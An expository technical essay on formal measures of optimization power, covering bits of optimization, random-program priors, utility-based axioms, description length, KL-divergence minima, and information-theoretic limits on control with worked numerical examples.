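A measure can depend on a choice of distribution and still be meaningful. KL divergence depends on one too, but its second distribution belongs to a code that an engineer is actually using, so the extra digits it counts are real. Bits of optimization are equally concrete when someone can draw from the default distribution, as with a language model or a shuffled deck. One of Yudkowsky's examples compared a Toyota Corolla with random arrangements of its roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Nobody draws from that distribution, so the score doesn't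 measure the length of any actual search, and the support for it is intuitive.

Yudkowsky also wrote that a high score is strong evidence that an optimizer is at work. The score does limit the false-alarm rate, because without an optimizer an outcome of 20 bits or more occurs at most about one time in a million. But a commenter noted that this reasoning is that of a p-value, which uses the chance of a result at least as extreme as the actual one. Evidence for an optimizer also depends on how probable the actual outcome would be if there were one. If every optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though it would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand.

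### Random programs as the default

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, has proposed a measure with a default that doesn't depend on an observer's knowledge of the agent. It scores a policy, meaning a complete rule for acting, instead of an outcome. The default is a random program written by tossing a coin for each binary digit, so any particular program of L digits has a probability of 2^(−L). This default is called a simplicity prior because it makes short programs much more probable than long ones. Given a utility function and a set of beliefs about the environment, Kosoy's measure is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a random program would achieve at least as much expected utility as the policy does.

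An earlier formulation also addresses whose goals to use. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that rewards exactly that behaviour. So a policy scores g only if every policy that does as well is at least g bits more complex than the goal and the beliefs together. A stone given the goal of not moving scores zero, because describing its goal takes as many bits as describing its behaviour. In a version for realistic agents, a program's complexity also increases with the time and memory it needs.

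The random-search theorem applies to this default as it does to any other, so it takes an average of 2^g random programs to match a policy with a score of g. A deeper result is the coding theorem that Leonid Levin published in 1974. Let m(x) be the probability that a random program prints a string x, and let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints it. Levin proved that K(x) equals log₂(1/m(x)), up to a constant that does not depend on x.

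The lower bound holds because the shortest program alone contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the probability, so no program for x can be shorter than log₂(1/m(x)). The upper bound is less obvious, because many longer programs might also print x and together make it much more probable than its shortest program alone would. Levin's argument is to run all programs in parallel and tally the probability each output has collected. The totals add up to at most 1, so by the Kraft inequality there is an unambiguous code that gives each output a codeword of about log₂(1/m(x)) digits. One fixed program can decode every codeword, so attaching x's codeword to that decoder makes a program for x, and the decoder's length is the constant. This is a true coding theorem for the task of writing the shortest program that prints x.

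Levin's theorem applies to individual strings, not to a set as a whole, but Kosoy's measure adds up the probability of every program that does well enough. A set can be probable even when each of its members is hard to specify. For example, some strings of a thousand digits have no program much shorter than themselves. A random program can quite easily print one of them by copying out a thousand coin tosses, but any particular one takes about a thousand digits to specify.

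Samuel Epstein and Levin closed most of this gap in 2011. They proved that a set's total probability is close to that of its most probable member, unless the set contains a lot of information about which programs eventually halt. The set of patternless strings is an exception, since no algorithm can pick them all out. For ordinary goals, a policy's score is therefore roughly the length of the shortest program a machine needs to do at least as well.

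Random programs thus give bits of optimization a much better theorem than random outcomes do, but the theorem rarely yields a usable number. No algorithm can compute K(x) or m(x) exactly for every string, because that would require knowing which programs halt. The constant also depends on the programming language, and switching languages can change a score by as much as the length of an interpreter that translates one into the other, which may be thousands of digits. That shift is negligible for a policy that scores millions of bits, but it can far exceed the scores in the running example. A rule such as "do what the sensor indicates" might take three digits to write in a language designed for sensors and several hundred in another, so the agent that is right nine times in ten has no definite score.

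## Measures of optimization built from utility functions

Bits of optimization depend only on how an outcome ranks, so they ignore how much better one outcome is than another. Alex Altair explained this limitation in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). Suppose two agents achieve outcomes of equal utility, and by default each had a 10% chance of doing at least as well. The first agent had nothing much better available, while the second missed some vastly better outcomes. Both score 3.32 bits, even though the first seems more impressive.

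Utilities would record the difference, but their zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Doubling all of a person's utilities, or adding 100 to each, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. A measure of optimization that changes under either operation therefore depends partly on the arbitrary choice of scale.

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel tried to avoid this by subtracting the worst outcome's utility from every utility. An outcome's score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of the default's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, the best contributes 4/7 of the expected utility and scores 0.81 bits. The second best scores 0, because it and the best together contribute all of the expected utility, and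 it would still score 0 if its utility were 0.1 or 3.9. The formula was meant to give more credit for a second-best outcome that is nearly as good as the best, so it fails in the case that motivated it.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected the formula for a different reason, that it depends on outcomes that cannot happen. Adding a terrible outcome of probability zero raises the score, although they wrote that it can make the score as low as one likes. With an impossible fourth outcome of utility −1,000, the score of the second-best outcome rises from 0 to 0.58 bits and that of the best from 0.81 to 1.58. These are almost exactly Yudkowsky's scores, because the other three outcomes are all about equally far above the impossible one in utility. Their objection still holds, because an impossible outcome should not change the score in either direction.

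In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky had suggested another way to use utilities. Someone who knows the utility function can rank whole plans by expected utility and measure how rare plans at least as good as the chosen one are among all possible plans. In the running example, suppose the agent reads a sensor that is right 90% of the time. It has four fixed plans: always 0, always 1, copy the sensor, or reverse it. Copying is the best of the four, so it scores 2 bits. Kosoy's measure does the same with random programs as the plans. The sizes of the utilities affect how the plans rank, but the score still doesn't show how much better one plan is than another.

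### Six conditions that lead back to expected utility

In a second post in 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that takes three inputs: the default distribution, the distribution of outcomes that an action produces, and a utility function. They set six formal conditions and one informal condition for it to meet.

1. Continuity: a slight change in any input changes the score only slightly.
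2. Invariance under scaling: multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
3. Invariance under shifts: so does adding the same number to every utility.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: an action scores zero if it leaves expected utility where the default had it.
5. Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility has a higher score.
6. Convex-linearity: if a coin toss decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores. The score of an action is then an average over outcomes, as entropy is an average of surprisals.
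7. The measure should be "interesting and not weird". An interesting measure would lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly, and a measure that depends on impossible outcomes is weird.

One reader questioned the fourth and fifth conditions. Robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it may be harder than getting a menial job, yet it may bring in less money. If optimization means achieving something difficult, the robbery should score higher. The reply was that one may want to count only useful optimization. Difficulty and usefulness are different quantities, and a measure that meets the fifth condition measures usefulness.

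Their Proposition 1 shows how little freedom the six formal conditions leave. Any measure that satisfies them has the form

score = c × (expected utility under the action − expected utility under the default),

where c is positive and may depend on the default and the utility function, but not on the action.

The proof starts from convex-linearity, which gives each outcome its own score and makes an action's score the average of these. Suppose the worst outcome has utility 0, the best has 4, and a third has 3. A gamble with a 3/4 chance of the best and a 1/4 chance of the worst also has an expected utility of 3. Any slightly better gamble scores more than the third outcome by strict monotonicity, and any slightly worse one scores less, so this gamble and the third outcome must have the same score. That score lies three quarters of the way from the worst outcome's score to the best's. The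 same argument works for every outcome, so scores are a straight-line function of utilities. The fourth condition fixes the height of the line by making the default average zero. The two invariance conditions require c to halve when the utilities double and to stay the same when they shift.

Conversely, any formula of this kind satisfies all six conditions if c varies continuously. The proposition has to exclude a utility function that values everything equally. Under the second condition, shrinking all the utilities towards equality never changes the score, so the score cannot fall smoothly to zero, which is the value the fourth condition requires at equality.

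In the running example, let a match have utility 1 and a miss 0. The agent raises expected utility from 0.5 to 0.9. Dividing this gain by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes gives 0.4, which is equivalent to moving 40 percentage points of probability from the worst outcome to the best. But including a catastrophe that cannot happen among the outcomes would widen the range and shrink the score. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of utility under the default gives 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. This avoids the catastrophe problem, but the measure is undefined when the default outcome is certain. A commenter on Altair's post suggested a similar divisor, the standard deviation across the agent's options.

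The six conditions allow both 0.4 and 0.8, and the difference is more than a choice of unit. Shannon's axioms also leave a constant open, but it is the same for every source, so they still determine whether one source has twice the entropy of another. Here c can differ from problem to problem, so the conditions don't determine which of two agents optimizes more when their problems differ. The support for such a measure comes from axioms, and these are weaker than Shannon's. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel took the proposition as moderately strong evidence that no measure meeting the six conditions would be interesting, though they allowed that a subtler choice of c might produce one that is.

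### Where Yudkowsky's and Altair's measures fail

Yudkowsky's measure satisfies both invariance conditions and convex-linearity but fails the other three. The blind policy averages 0.5 bits, which violates the zero condition. For strict monotonicity, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel used the three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4. One action always produces the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3 and it scores 0.58 bits. Another gives even odds of the best and worst outcomes, so its expected utility is only 2, but it scores 0.79 bits. It also scores higher than the default, which averages 0.72 bits and has an expected utility of 2.33. Continuity fails when outcomes tie. If the worst outcome's utility rises from 0 to 3, the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits until the two utilities are equal, then drops to 0.

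Altair compared expected utility over time instead of between two distributions. He wanted the measure to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted constant optimization power to produce exponential growth, because optimizers tend to improve themselves and get larger returns. The rate of change of expected utility has the right sign but doesn't meet the growth requirement. Dividing it by expected utility meets that requirement but gives the wrong sign when expected utility is negative. Altair tentatively settled on dividing by the absolute value of expected utility, though he objected that absolute values seemed ad hoc and that the formula has a singularity where expected utility is zero.

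For a single step in the running example, this formula gives (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8. If a match is worth 11 and a miss 10, which expresses the same preferences, it gives 0.4/10.5 = 0.04. If they are worth 0.5 and −0.5, the default's expected utility is zero and the score is infinite. Altair defended the formula by suggesting that utility may have a natural zero, the state of having no resources and so being unable to do anything. He concluded that there might be more to utility than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But resources are different from preferences, and a person with no money can still prefer one misfortune to another by any amount.

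One commenter also objected to the requirement of exponential growth, and thought that constant power should give slower growth and that exponential growth should require growing power. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) called the attempt promising but inconclusive.

### Utility as the length of a description

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) connects utility to a real coding theorem. A model of how the world should look has an ideal code, which can be used to describe the actual world. Optimizing means changing the world so that its average description becomes shorter. In Wentworth's example, a house is probable under the model, so a finished house has a short codeword and piles of lumber have long ones. Building the house therefore shortens the description.

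As with any code built for the wrong probabilities, the average length is the entropy of the actual distribution plus its KL divergence from the model. This sum, the cross-entropy, is the average length for one particular code, whereas the least possible average length is the entropy alone.

To turn a utility function u into a model, Wentworth gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2^(αu), where α is any positive number. The ideal codeword for an outcome then has c − αu binary digits, where c is the same for every outcome. Minimizing the average codeword length is therefore the same as maximizing expected utility, and an action shortens the average codeword by α times the expected utility it adds.

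| α | Digits for a match | Digits for a miss | Default average | Agent's average | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.585 | 1.585 | 1.085 | 0.685 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.322 | 2.322 | 1.322 | 0.522 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 10.001 | 5.001 | 1.001 | 4.0 |

The saving is 0.4α bits, so doubling the utility scale doubles the bits. One digit is enough to record whether the agent matched the state, and the agent can save four only because the last code uses ten digits for every miss. Wentworth noted that α can be chosen freely and that changing it doesn't affect an agent's choices. But this freedom means the theorem can't measure how much optimization there is. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concluded that the extra bits are simply the extra units of utility under another name. If a company actually stored its records in such a code, the digits would be real and the code would determine α, but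 preferences alone don't determine it.

A reader of Wentworth's post also asked how description length, which cannot fall below zero, could represent a utility with no upper bound. Wentworth replied that every description may then be infinitely long while the differences between lengths, which are all we need to compare actions, remain finite.

Another reader doubted that optimizing is the same as compressing. Suppose a world has 2¹⁰⁰ states, of which a random quarter have utility 0 and the rest have utility 1. Guaranteeing a good state narrows the possibilities only from 100 bits to 99.58, and the reader objected that this reduction of 0.42 bits need not be proportional to the gain in utility. The objection is correct, but it applies to Yudkowsky's measure, which equals that reduction. Wentworth's saving is 0.25α, which is proportional to the gain by construction and whose size depends on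 α.

Wentworth's reformulation still gives utility an interpretation. If an agent cannot change the entropy of the world, it can shorten the description only by reducing the KL divergence, so maximizing utility amounts to making the world resemble the model. This can fail if the agent can change the entropy. With α = 1, the model in the running example has a match two thirds of the time. An agent that matched that often would reproduce the model exactly but need 0.918 digits per case, while an agent that always matched would resemble the model less and need only 0.585. Wentworth handles such cases by adding irrelevant random variables to the description until every action leaves the same total entropy.

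### The least disturbance that does as well

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also presented a proposal by Scott Garrabrant, which drops convex-linearity and keeps the other five formal conditions. It starts from a measure of how much an action disturbs the default distribution, regardless of anybody's goals. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, the score is

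min D(p‖q), over all distributions q with at least the action's expected utility,

where p is the default and D(p‖q) is the average of log₂(p/q) under p.

The action that produces the middle of the three outcomes for certain has infinite divergence, because it rules out two outcomes that can happen by default. But giving the outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, from worst to best, also yields an expected utility of 3, with a divergence of only 0.138 bits. The action therefore scores 0.138 bits, and the rest of its disturbance did not raise expected utility. The running example has only two outcomes, so the agent's own distribution has the lowest divergence of any that does as well, and the agent scores 0.737 bits.

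The score is not linear, so it applies to a distribution and not to individual outcomes. An agent that is right 90% of the time in half of all cases and guesses at random in the other half is right 70% of the time overall. It scores 0.126 bits, about a third of the 0.368 bits that averaging the scores for the two halves would give.

Actions that lower expected utility get a negative score. Its size is the smallest change to the action's distribution that would bring expected utility back to the default's level, measured by the divergence from the action's distribution to the changed one. An agent that is wrong 90% of the time therefore scores −0.531 bits, while one that is right 90% of the time scores +0.737 bits.

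### What each direction of the divergence measures

Because the scores are unequal, we need to decide which direction of KL divergence is right. Two standard theorems give each direction a use. This interpretation applies those theorems to the formula from Garrabrant, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, who did not claim it themselves.

D(q‖p), the divergence from the alternative to the default, measures how hard it is to match the agent's average by luck. Suppose a blind policy acts in n cases. There are about 2^(0.469n) ways for it to match in at least 90% of them, each with probability 2^(−n), so the chance of doing so is about 2^(−0.531n). Sanov's theorem generalizes this count. To find the probability that a sample average reaches a given value, TU Berlin's *Sanov's Theorem (Preview)* uses the set of all distributions with at least that mean. The probability falls as 2^(−nD), where D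 is the smallest divergence of any distribution in the set from the true one. This is Garrabrant's minimum with the two distributions swapped. The upper and lower bounds on the probability have the same exponent.

This is also Yudkowsky's measure, applied to the total utility of a long run and divided by the number of cases. A run with 90% matches scores 0.65 bits per case when n = 10, 0.56 when n = 100 and 0.54 when n = 1,000, approaching 0.531. The default's score per case approaches zero, so the awkward baseline of 0.5 bits disappears. The measure is matched to the task of redrawing entire runs until one does as well. Getting 90 matches in 100 cases this way would take about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ runs. As with the clicking lock, a searcher that can keep the matches and redraw only the misses needs far less, about 180 draws of single cases.

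TU Berlin's *Sanov's Theorem and Large Deviations* warns that students often write the two distributions in the wrong order, which gives the exponent for hypothesis testing instead. Garrabrant's formula uses that hypothesis-testing order, so its D(p‖q) describes how well a test can tell an optimizer from the default. An inspector sees n results and must not mistake the default for an optimizer more than, say, 5% of the time. By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, the best test misses an optimizer with a probability of about 2^(−nD(p‖q)), and no test has a better exponent. For example, an agent that is right 90% of the time passes for a blind one if about half its actions are right. There are about 2ⁿ such records, each with a probability of (0.9 × 0.1)^(n/2) = 0.3ⁿ, so the agent passes with a probability of about 0.6ⁿ, or 2^(−0.737n).

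Garrabrant's minimum fits this task too. *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements* (2013) extends the lemma to closed, convex sets of distributions, and the distributions with at least a given expected utility form such a set. The exponent is the smallest divergence between the two sets, even if an adversary chooses a new distribution for each case based on earlier results. So the minimum of D(p‖q) measures how quickly an inspector can catch an optimizer that must do at least this well but otherwise tries to look like the default. In the three-outcome example, the hardest optimizer to catch uses the probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

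The default may be uncertain. *A doubly composite Chernoff-Stein lemma and its applications* (2025) studies tests in which both hypotheses are sets of distributions, and notes that adding all mixtures of a set's members to that set does not change the exponent.

The three measures separate most clearly for very accurate agents.

| Share of matches | Gain in expected utility | Luck: D(q‖p), bits per case | Detection: D(p‖q), bits per case |
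|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.126 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.531 | 0.737 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.919 | 2.33 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1 | infinite |

A blind policy has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being right n times in a row, so even a perfect record provides only 1 bit of evidence per case against luck. Detection has no such limit, because an inspector who attributes only records with a miss to the default never overlooks an agent that always matches.

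### Whether to look for such a measure at all

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel doubted the premise of their own project, writing that utility functions might already be the right quantity, since they measure optimization directly whereas probability does not directly measure information. This must be correct for choosing between actions, because any acceptable measure has to be strictly monotone and therefore ranks actions exactly as expected utility does. Such a measure could still be useful for comparing agents with different problems, where utilities have no common unit. For example, two agents that each score 0.531 bits of luck per case are equally hard to match by chance, whatever their goals.

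They also considered that the right quantity might have nothing to do with utility, a view Altair had by then come to hold. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argued that natural selection and gradient descent (repeatedly adjusting a program's settings in whichever direction reduces its error) only push a state up an ordering. Agents need utilities because they have to choose between uncertain results. For example, one option might give a 70% chance of the second best of five states and a 30% chance of the fourth best, while another gives a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst.

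*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) objects that nearly all real environments are uncertain, so comparing optimizers requires numerical values for states. An ordering is enough when each process leads to one definite outcome. Bits of optimization can supply numerical values from an ordering and a default distribution, but comparing optimizers then amounts to comparing their expected reward. This reward is strange because it is based on an outcome's rarity instead of its value, which is why the coin toss between best and worst could outscore a safer action that was better on average.

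Finally, they worried that the analogy with information theory might put form over substance, and thought a clear use should guide the search instead. Garrabrant's measure supports their view. The five conditions it satisfies do not determine the direction of the divergence, so they allow both 0.531 and 0.737, and the right choice depends on the use. Somebody who wants to know whether luck could explain a record needs the first number, and somebody designing a monitor that must catch optimizers needs the second. Rényi's weakened axioms similarly left the order of the entropy open until Campbell specified a penalty on long codewords.

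MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel recommended that anyone continuing the work try axioms about sequences of optimization events. One such axiom would be that optimization adds up across independent events, as information does. The luck exponent satisfies this for repeated copies of one problem but not in general. Suppose an agent matches one binary state 90% of the time and guesses blindly on another, matching it half the time, and only the total number of matches counts. Chance can reach the same average by matching both states 70% of the time, so adding the second state reduces the agent's score from 0.531 bits to 2 × 0.119 = 0.237 bits.

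Their other suggestion was that successive improvements should add up, so that going from a first distribution to a second and then to a third scores the same as going directly from the first to the third. The luck exponent fails here as well. Raising the share of matches from 50% to 70% scores 0.119 bits and raising it from 70% to 90% scores 0.168, for a total of 0.287, but going directly from 50% to 90% scores 0.531. The gain in expected utility, divided by a fixed range, does add up, since each step scores 0.2 and the direct change scores 0.4.

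## Entropy reduction: optimizing systems and the information they need

Bits of optimization and utility-based measures all require someone to specify what the optimizer prefers. In 2020 Alex Flint, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a definition that depends only on how a physical system behaves. Under this definition, an optimizing system tends to end up in a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it along the way.

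One of Flint's examples is a ball in a valley. Wherever it starts on the slopes, it rolls down, loses speed to friction and stops at the bottom. A kick halfway down only delays the ball, unless it sends the ball over the ridge. Another example is a computer that finds the square root of 2 by starting from a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If a fault changes the guess midway, the program continues from the new value and still finds the answer. But if a program is adding up a list of numbers, a fault in the running total carries through to the result.

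The definition doesn't yield a number. An obvious candidate for one is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the basin's size to the target's size. Suppose the square-root program works from any positive guess up to 4 and finishes within 0.001 of the answer. The basin is then 4 wide and the target 0.002 wide, a ratio of 2,000, which gives 10.97 bits.

This equals the bits of optimization when the default is a guess drawn uniformly from the basin, so random search would take 2,000 attempts on average. Like those bits, the ratio depends on how outcomes are counted. If the program stored the square of each guess instead of the guess, the same calculation would give 11.47 bits. The ratio also leaves out the last part of Flint's definition, since it can be the same for a system that recovers from a large disturbance and one that fails to recover from a small one.

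### The heat cost of erasure

Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat. If a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, resetting it to 0 releases at least kT ln 2 joules, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The minimum is proportional to the number of bits by which the memory's entropy falls, and in principle a slow enough process comes as close to it as desired. Landauer's bound therefore has both parts of a coding theorem, a limit on how little of a resource (here, heat) a task requires and a way to approach that limit.

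If a memory is equally likely to start anywhere in the basin and to finish anywhere in the target, its entropy falls by exactly the logarithm of the ratio of the basin's size to the target's. The bound for the square-root program is then about 3.1 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

But this task gives an operational meaning to entropy reduction, which is different from optimization. The choice of target doesn't affect the heat that must be released, so setting 20 random switches to the combination that opens a lock must release as much heat as setting them to any other fixed pattern. The size of the basin also matters only if the starting point is uncertain. A computer with a separate record of the initial guess could in principle reach the answer by reversible steps and avoid releasing this heat, even with the same basin and target. The bound holds for the ball but is irrelevant, because a one-kilogram ball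 that descends one metre gives off nearly 10 joules, which depends on the height of the slope and not on how many places the ball could have started from.

### What a controller gains by sensing

Earplugs reduce noise without detecting it. Noise-cancelling headphones detect it with a microphone and play an inverted wave, which works better but requires information about the sound. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proved a limit on this kind of advantage. Let X be the state of a system before a controller acts, A the action and Y the state afterwards. Then

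H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A),

where I(X; A) is the mutual information between state and action, and B is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy achieves from any starting distribution. A controller whose actions carry three bits of information about the state can therefore remove at most three bits more than B.

The proof has four steps.

1. Consider only the cases in which the controller takes one particular action. In those cases it does what a blind policy would do if it always took that action, starting from the states that lead the controller to choose it. The entropy therefore falls by at most B.
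2. Average over all the actions. For somebody who knows which action the controller took, the final entropy is at least H(X|A) − B, where H(X|A) is the average uncertainty about the initial state given the action.
3. Somebody who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state, so H(Y) is at least H(X|A) − B too.
4. Subtract both sides from H(X). The reduction is at most H(X) − H(X|A) + B, and H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information.

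In the running example, let the outcome be the exclusive-or (XOR) of state and action, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. A fixed action either leaves the state alone or flips it, so no blind policy can reduce the entropy, and B = 0. The state has 1 bit of entropy. The agent makes the outcome 0 nine times in ten, which leaves 0.469 bits. The reduction of 0.531 bits equals the mutual information. Touchette and Lloyd use the same system with an arbitrary error rate and find that the reduction always equals the bound when the state is fair.

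When the state is biased, the agent usually doesn't meet the bound. Suppose the state is 1 nine times in ten and the agent is as accurate as before in each state. The outcome is still 0 nine times in ten, so the state and the outcome each have 0.469 bits of entropy. The agent has removed no entropy, even though its actions carry 0.211 bits of information about the state. When the agent takes action 0, it is wrong half the time, and when it takes action 1, it is right almost 99% of the time. The outcome therefore depends on the action, which makes the third step of the proof loose by 0.211 bits. Touchette and Lloyd prove that when every action changes the entropy by the same fixed amount, a controller meets the bound only if the outcome is independent of its action.

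Sometimes a better controller closes the gap. Suppose an object's position follows a normal distribution, and a sensor measures it with normal errors of the same variance. The reading carries half a bit of information about the position. If the controller moves the object back by the full reading, the sensor's error becomes the new uncertainty in position, and the entropy stays the same. If it moves the object back by half the reading, the variance halves and the entropy falls by half a bit, the most the theorem allows.

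B can also be negative, because in a chaotic system every available action may increase the entropy. Touchette and Lloyd simulated about 10,000 trajectories of the logistic map, a standard example of chaos, while a controller made small adjustments to hold the system near an unstable point. When the sensor shows only which interval of a grid the system is in, the theorem implies that the controller cannot confine the system to a region narrower than a certain multiple of the interval's width. For the four points they tried, the multiple ranged from 1.19 to 1.73, and the simulated controller came close to this limit. When the sensor's errors were normally distributed, the controller fell well short of the corresponding limit.

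They also express the theorem in terms of heat. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that measures the molecules of a gas and uses the results to cool it. For each bit it measures, any such device can extract at most kT ln 2 joules more than a blind device could. The 0.531 bits measured by the agent in the running example would let it extract at most 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ extra joules at room temperature. By Landauer's bound, wiping the device's memory afterwards releases at least as much heat as its measurements helped it extract.

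### A guessing game with five-bit strings

The theorem gives a converse, and a simple game shows how far a controller can fall below that limit. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs its own string. The player tries to minimize the output's entropy.

A player who sees none of the bits does best by entering any string except 00000, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 two times in 32 rather than one, which lowers its entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees the first bit can copy it and fill in the rest with 1s. This strategy matches two of the 32 strings, and each further bit the player sees doubles the number of matches.

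| Bits seen | Chance of output 00000 | Output entropy (bits) | Reduction (bits) | Limit from the theorem (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/32 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/32 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 5/32 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 9/32 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 17/32 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The limits start at 1 because B is 1 bit in this game. If the computer chose only between 00000 and 11111, with equal probability, a blind player who entered 11111 would reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.

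The first bit seen lowers the output entropy by only 0.09 bits, and the last by 2.83 bits. The theorem limits only the total reduction, so one more bit of information can remove more than one bit of entropy.

An observer can use the theorem to infer how much information a player used. If the output entropy is 2.83 bits, the reduction of 2.17 bits exceeds B by 1.17, so the player must have used at least 1.17 bits, though the true figure is 4. The observer can get a better lower bound by changing the starting distribution. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player matches every time and removes all 4 bits of entropy, which proves that the player used at least 3 bits of information.

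A harsher version of the game closes the gap. When the strings don't match, the computer now outputs one of the 31 strings other than 00000 at random. A blind player does best by starting with no uncertainty and keeping it that way, so B is 0. The player who sees four bits still removes 4 bits of entropy when every string ends in 1, and the observer can now infer all 4 bits.

This version also shows why B has to cover every starting distribution. Suppose the computer picks one of two strings with equal probability. A player who sees the string uses 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. A blind player can match it at most half the time, and the random outputs after a miss raise the entropy from 1 bit to 3.48 bits. If B were the best blind result from this start alone, it would be −2.48 bits, and the theorem would wrongly rule out any reduction. B has to include what a blind policy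 could do from a start with no uncertainty, because seeing the string leaves the player with no uncertainty about it.

### Fifty bits that unlock a million

Wentworth similarly asked how many more bits of optimization an agent can perform if it observes one more bit. He measured optimization as the ability to steer towards many different goals. The agent receives a randomly chosen goal and acts, and an onlooker tries to infer the goal from the outcome. The number of bits of optimization is the maximum mutual information between goal and outcome over all the ways the agent could act. An agent that can produce any of eight outcomes on request therefore has 3 bits. Wentworth conjectured that observing k bits adds at most k bits of optimization.

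The XOR system fits the conjecture. A blind agent has no influence over the outcome, because a fair state makes the outcome 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the agent does. An agent that sees the state can produce whichever outcome is requested, which is 1 bit of optimization for 1 bit observed. If it reads the state through a sensor that is right 90% of the time, it produces the requested outcome 90% of the time. The goal and outcome are then related like the input and output of Shannon's line with a 10% error rate, which has a capacity of 0.531 bits.

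But the conjecture is false, and Wentworth gave a counterexample. A random 50-bit password guards a channel that carries a million bits. The agent submits a password and a message. If the password is right, the outcome is the message, and otherwise it is all zeros. An agent that knows the password can produce any of 2^1,000,000 outcomes, so it has a million bits of optimization. An agent that has to guess gets the message through with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so it has about a billionth of a bit. Observing the 50 bits of the password therefore adds almost exactly a million bits of optimization. An agent that knows only 49 of them gets the message through half the time and has about 500,000 bits of optimization, so learning the last bit of the password adds another 500,000. Longer messages would raise these figures without limit.

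Both the agent and the blind agent it is compared with know that the lock exists and how it works, so the only difference between them is the 50-bit password. The effect doesn't depend on destroying information, because a simple lock can be built from reversible logic gates. The version with one common type of gate does use up two specially prepared memory bits.

The counterexample is consistent with the Touchette–Lloyd theorem because the two use different measures of optimization. Wentworth's measure is high when the agent can produce many different outcomes, while entropy reduction is high when the outcome is always the same. If an agent has the password and its goal is chosen at random, the outcome is a random million-bit string, which has the maximum entropy for its length. An agent that always enters a wrong password always produces all zeros, so the outcome has no entropy, but the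 agent does no optimization in Wentworth's sense.

Wentworth's comparison and Touchette and Lloyd's theorem also use different baselines. Suppose instead that the channel protects a million bits of random data. The right password lets an agent overwrite the data with zeros, and a wrong one leaves it unchanged. An agent that knows the password removes a million bits of entropy. In Wentworth's comparison, the password is random and the blind agent almost never guesses it. Touchette and Lloyd's baseline B also covers the case where the password is always the same, and there a blind policy that always enters that password removes a million bits too. B is therefore at least a million bits, and by the theorem an agent that sees the password can remove at most 50 bits more than B.

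### Steering towards a goal

Entropy reduction does not depend on which outcome an agent brings about. In the running example, an agent that mismatches the state 90% of the time removes 0.531 bits, as much as one that matches it 90% of the time. Replacing entropy with expected utility in the theorem doesn't help, because an agent's average gain in utility cannot exceed its gain from the most favourable combination of starting state and action, and a blind policy can achieve that gain if it starts in that state. With B defined as before, no agent exceeds it, so the inequality is true but we can never infer from it that an agent used information.

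In August 2026 a research fellow at Dovetail Research, a group that studies the mathematics of agents, extended the theorem to agents that steer towards a goal distribution, which can be a single outcome or a mixture of outcomes. A good poker player, for instance, should sometimes raise, sometimes call and sometimes fold with the same cards in the same position. If the player always raised, their actions would have lower entropy but they would play worse.

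The loss in this version is the KL divergence from the goal distribution to the distribution of outcomes that the agent produces, averaged over the states of the world. If the goal is to succeed every time, the loss in each state is log₂ of one over the chance of success. The baseline is the lowest loss of any blind policy facing the actual starting distribution, so an artificial choice of start no longer inflates it. The theorem then has the form

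I(X; A) ≥ baseline loss − agent's loss − correction.

A more general version lets the baseline policy see part of the information about the world and measures how much more the agent uses.

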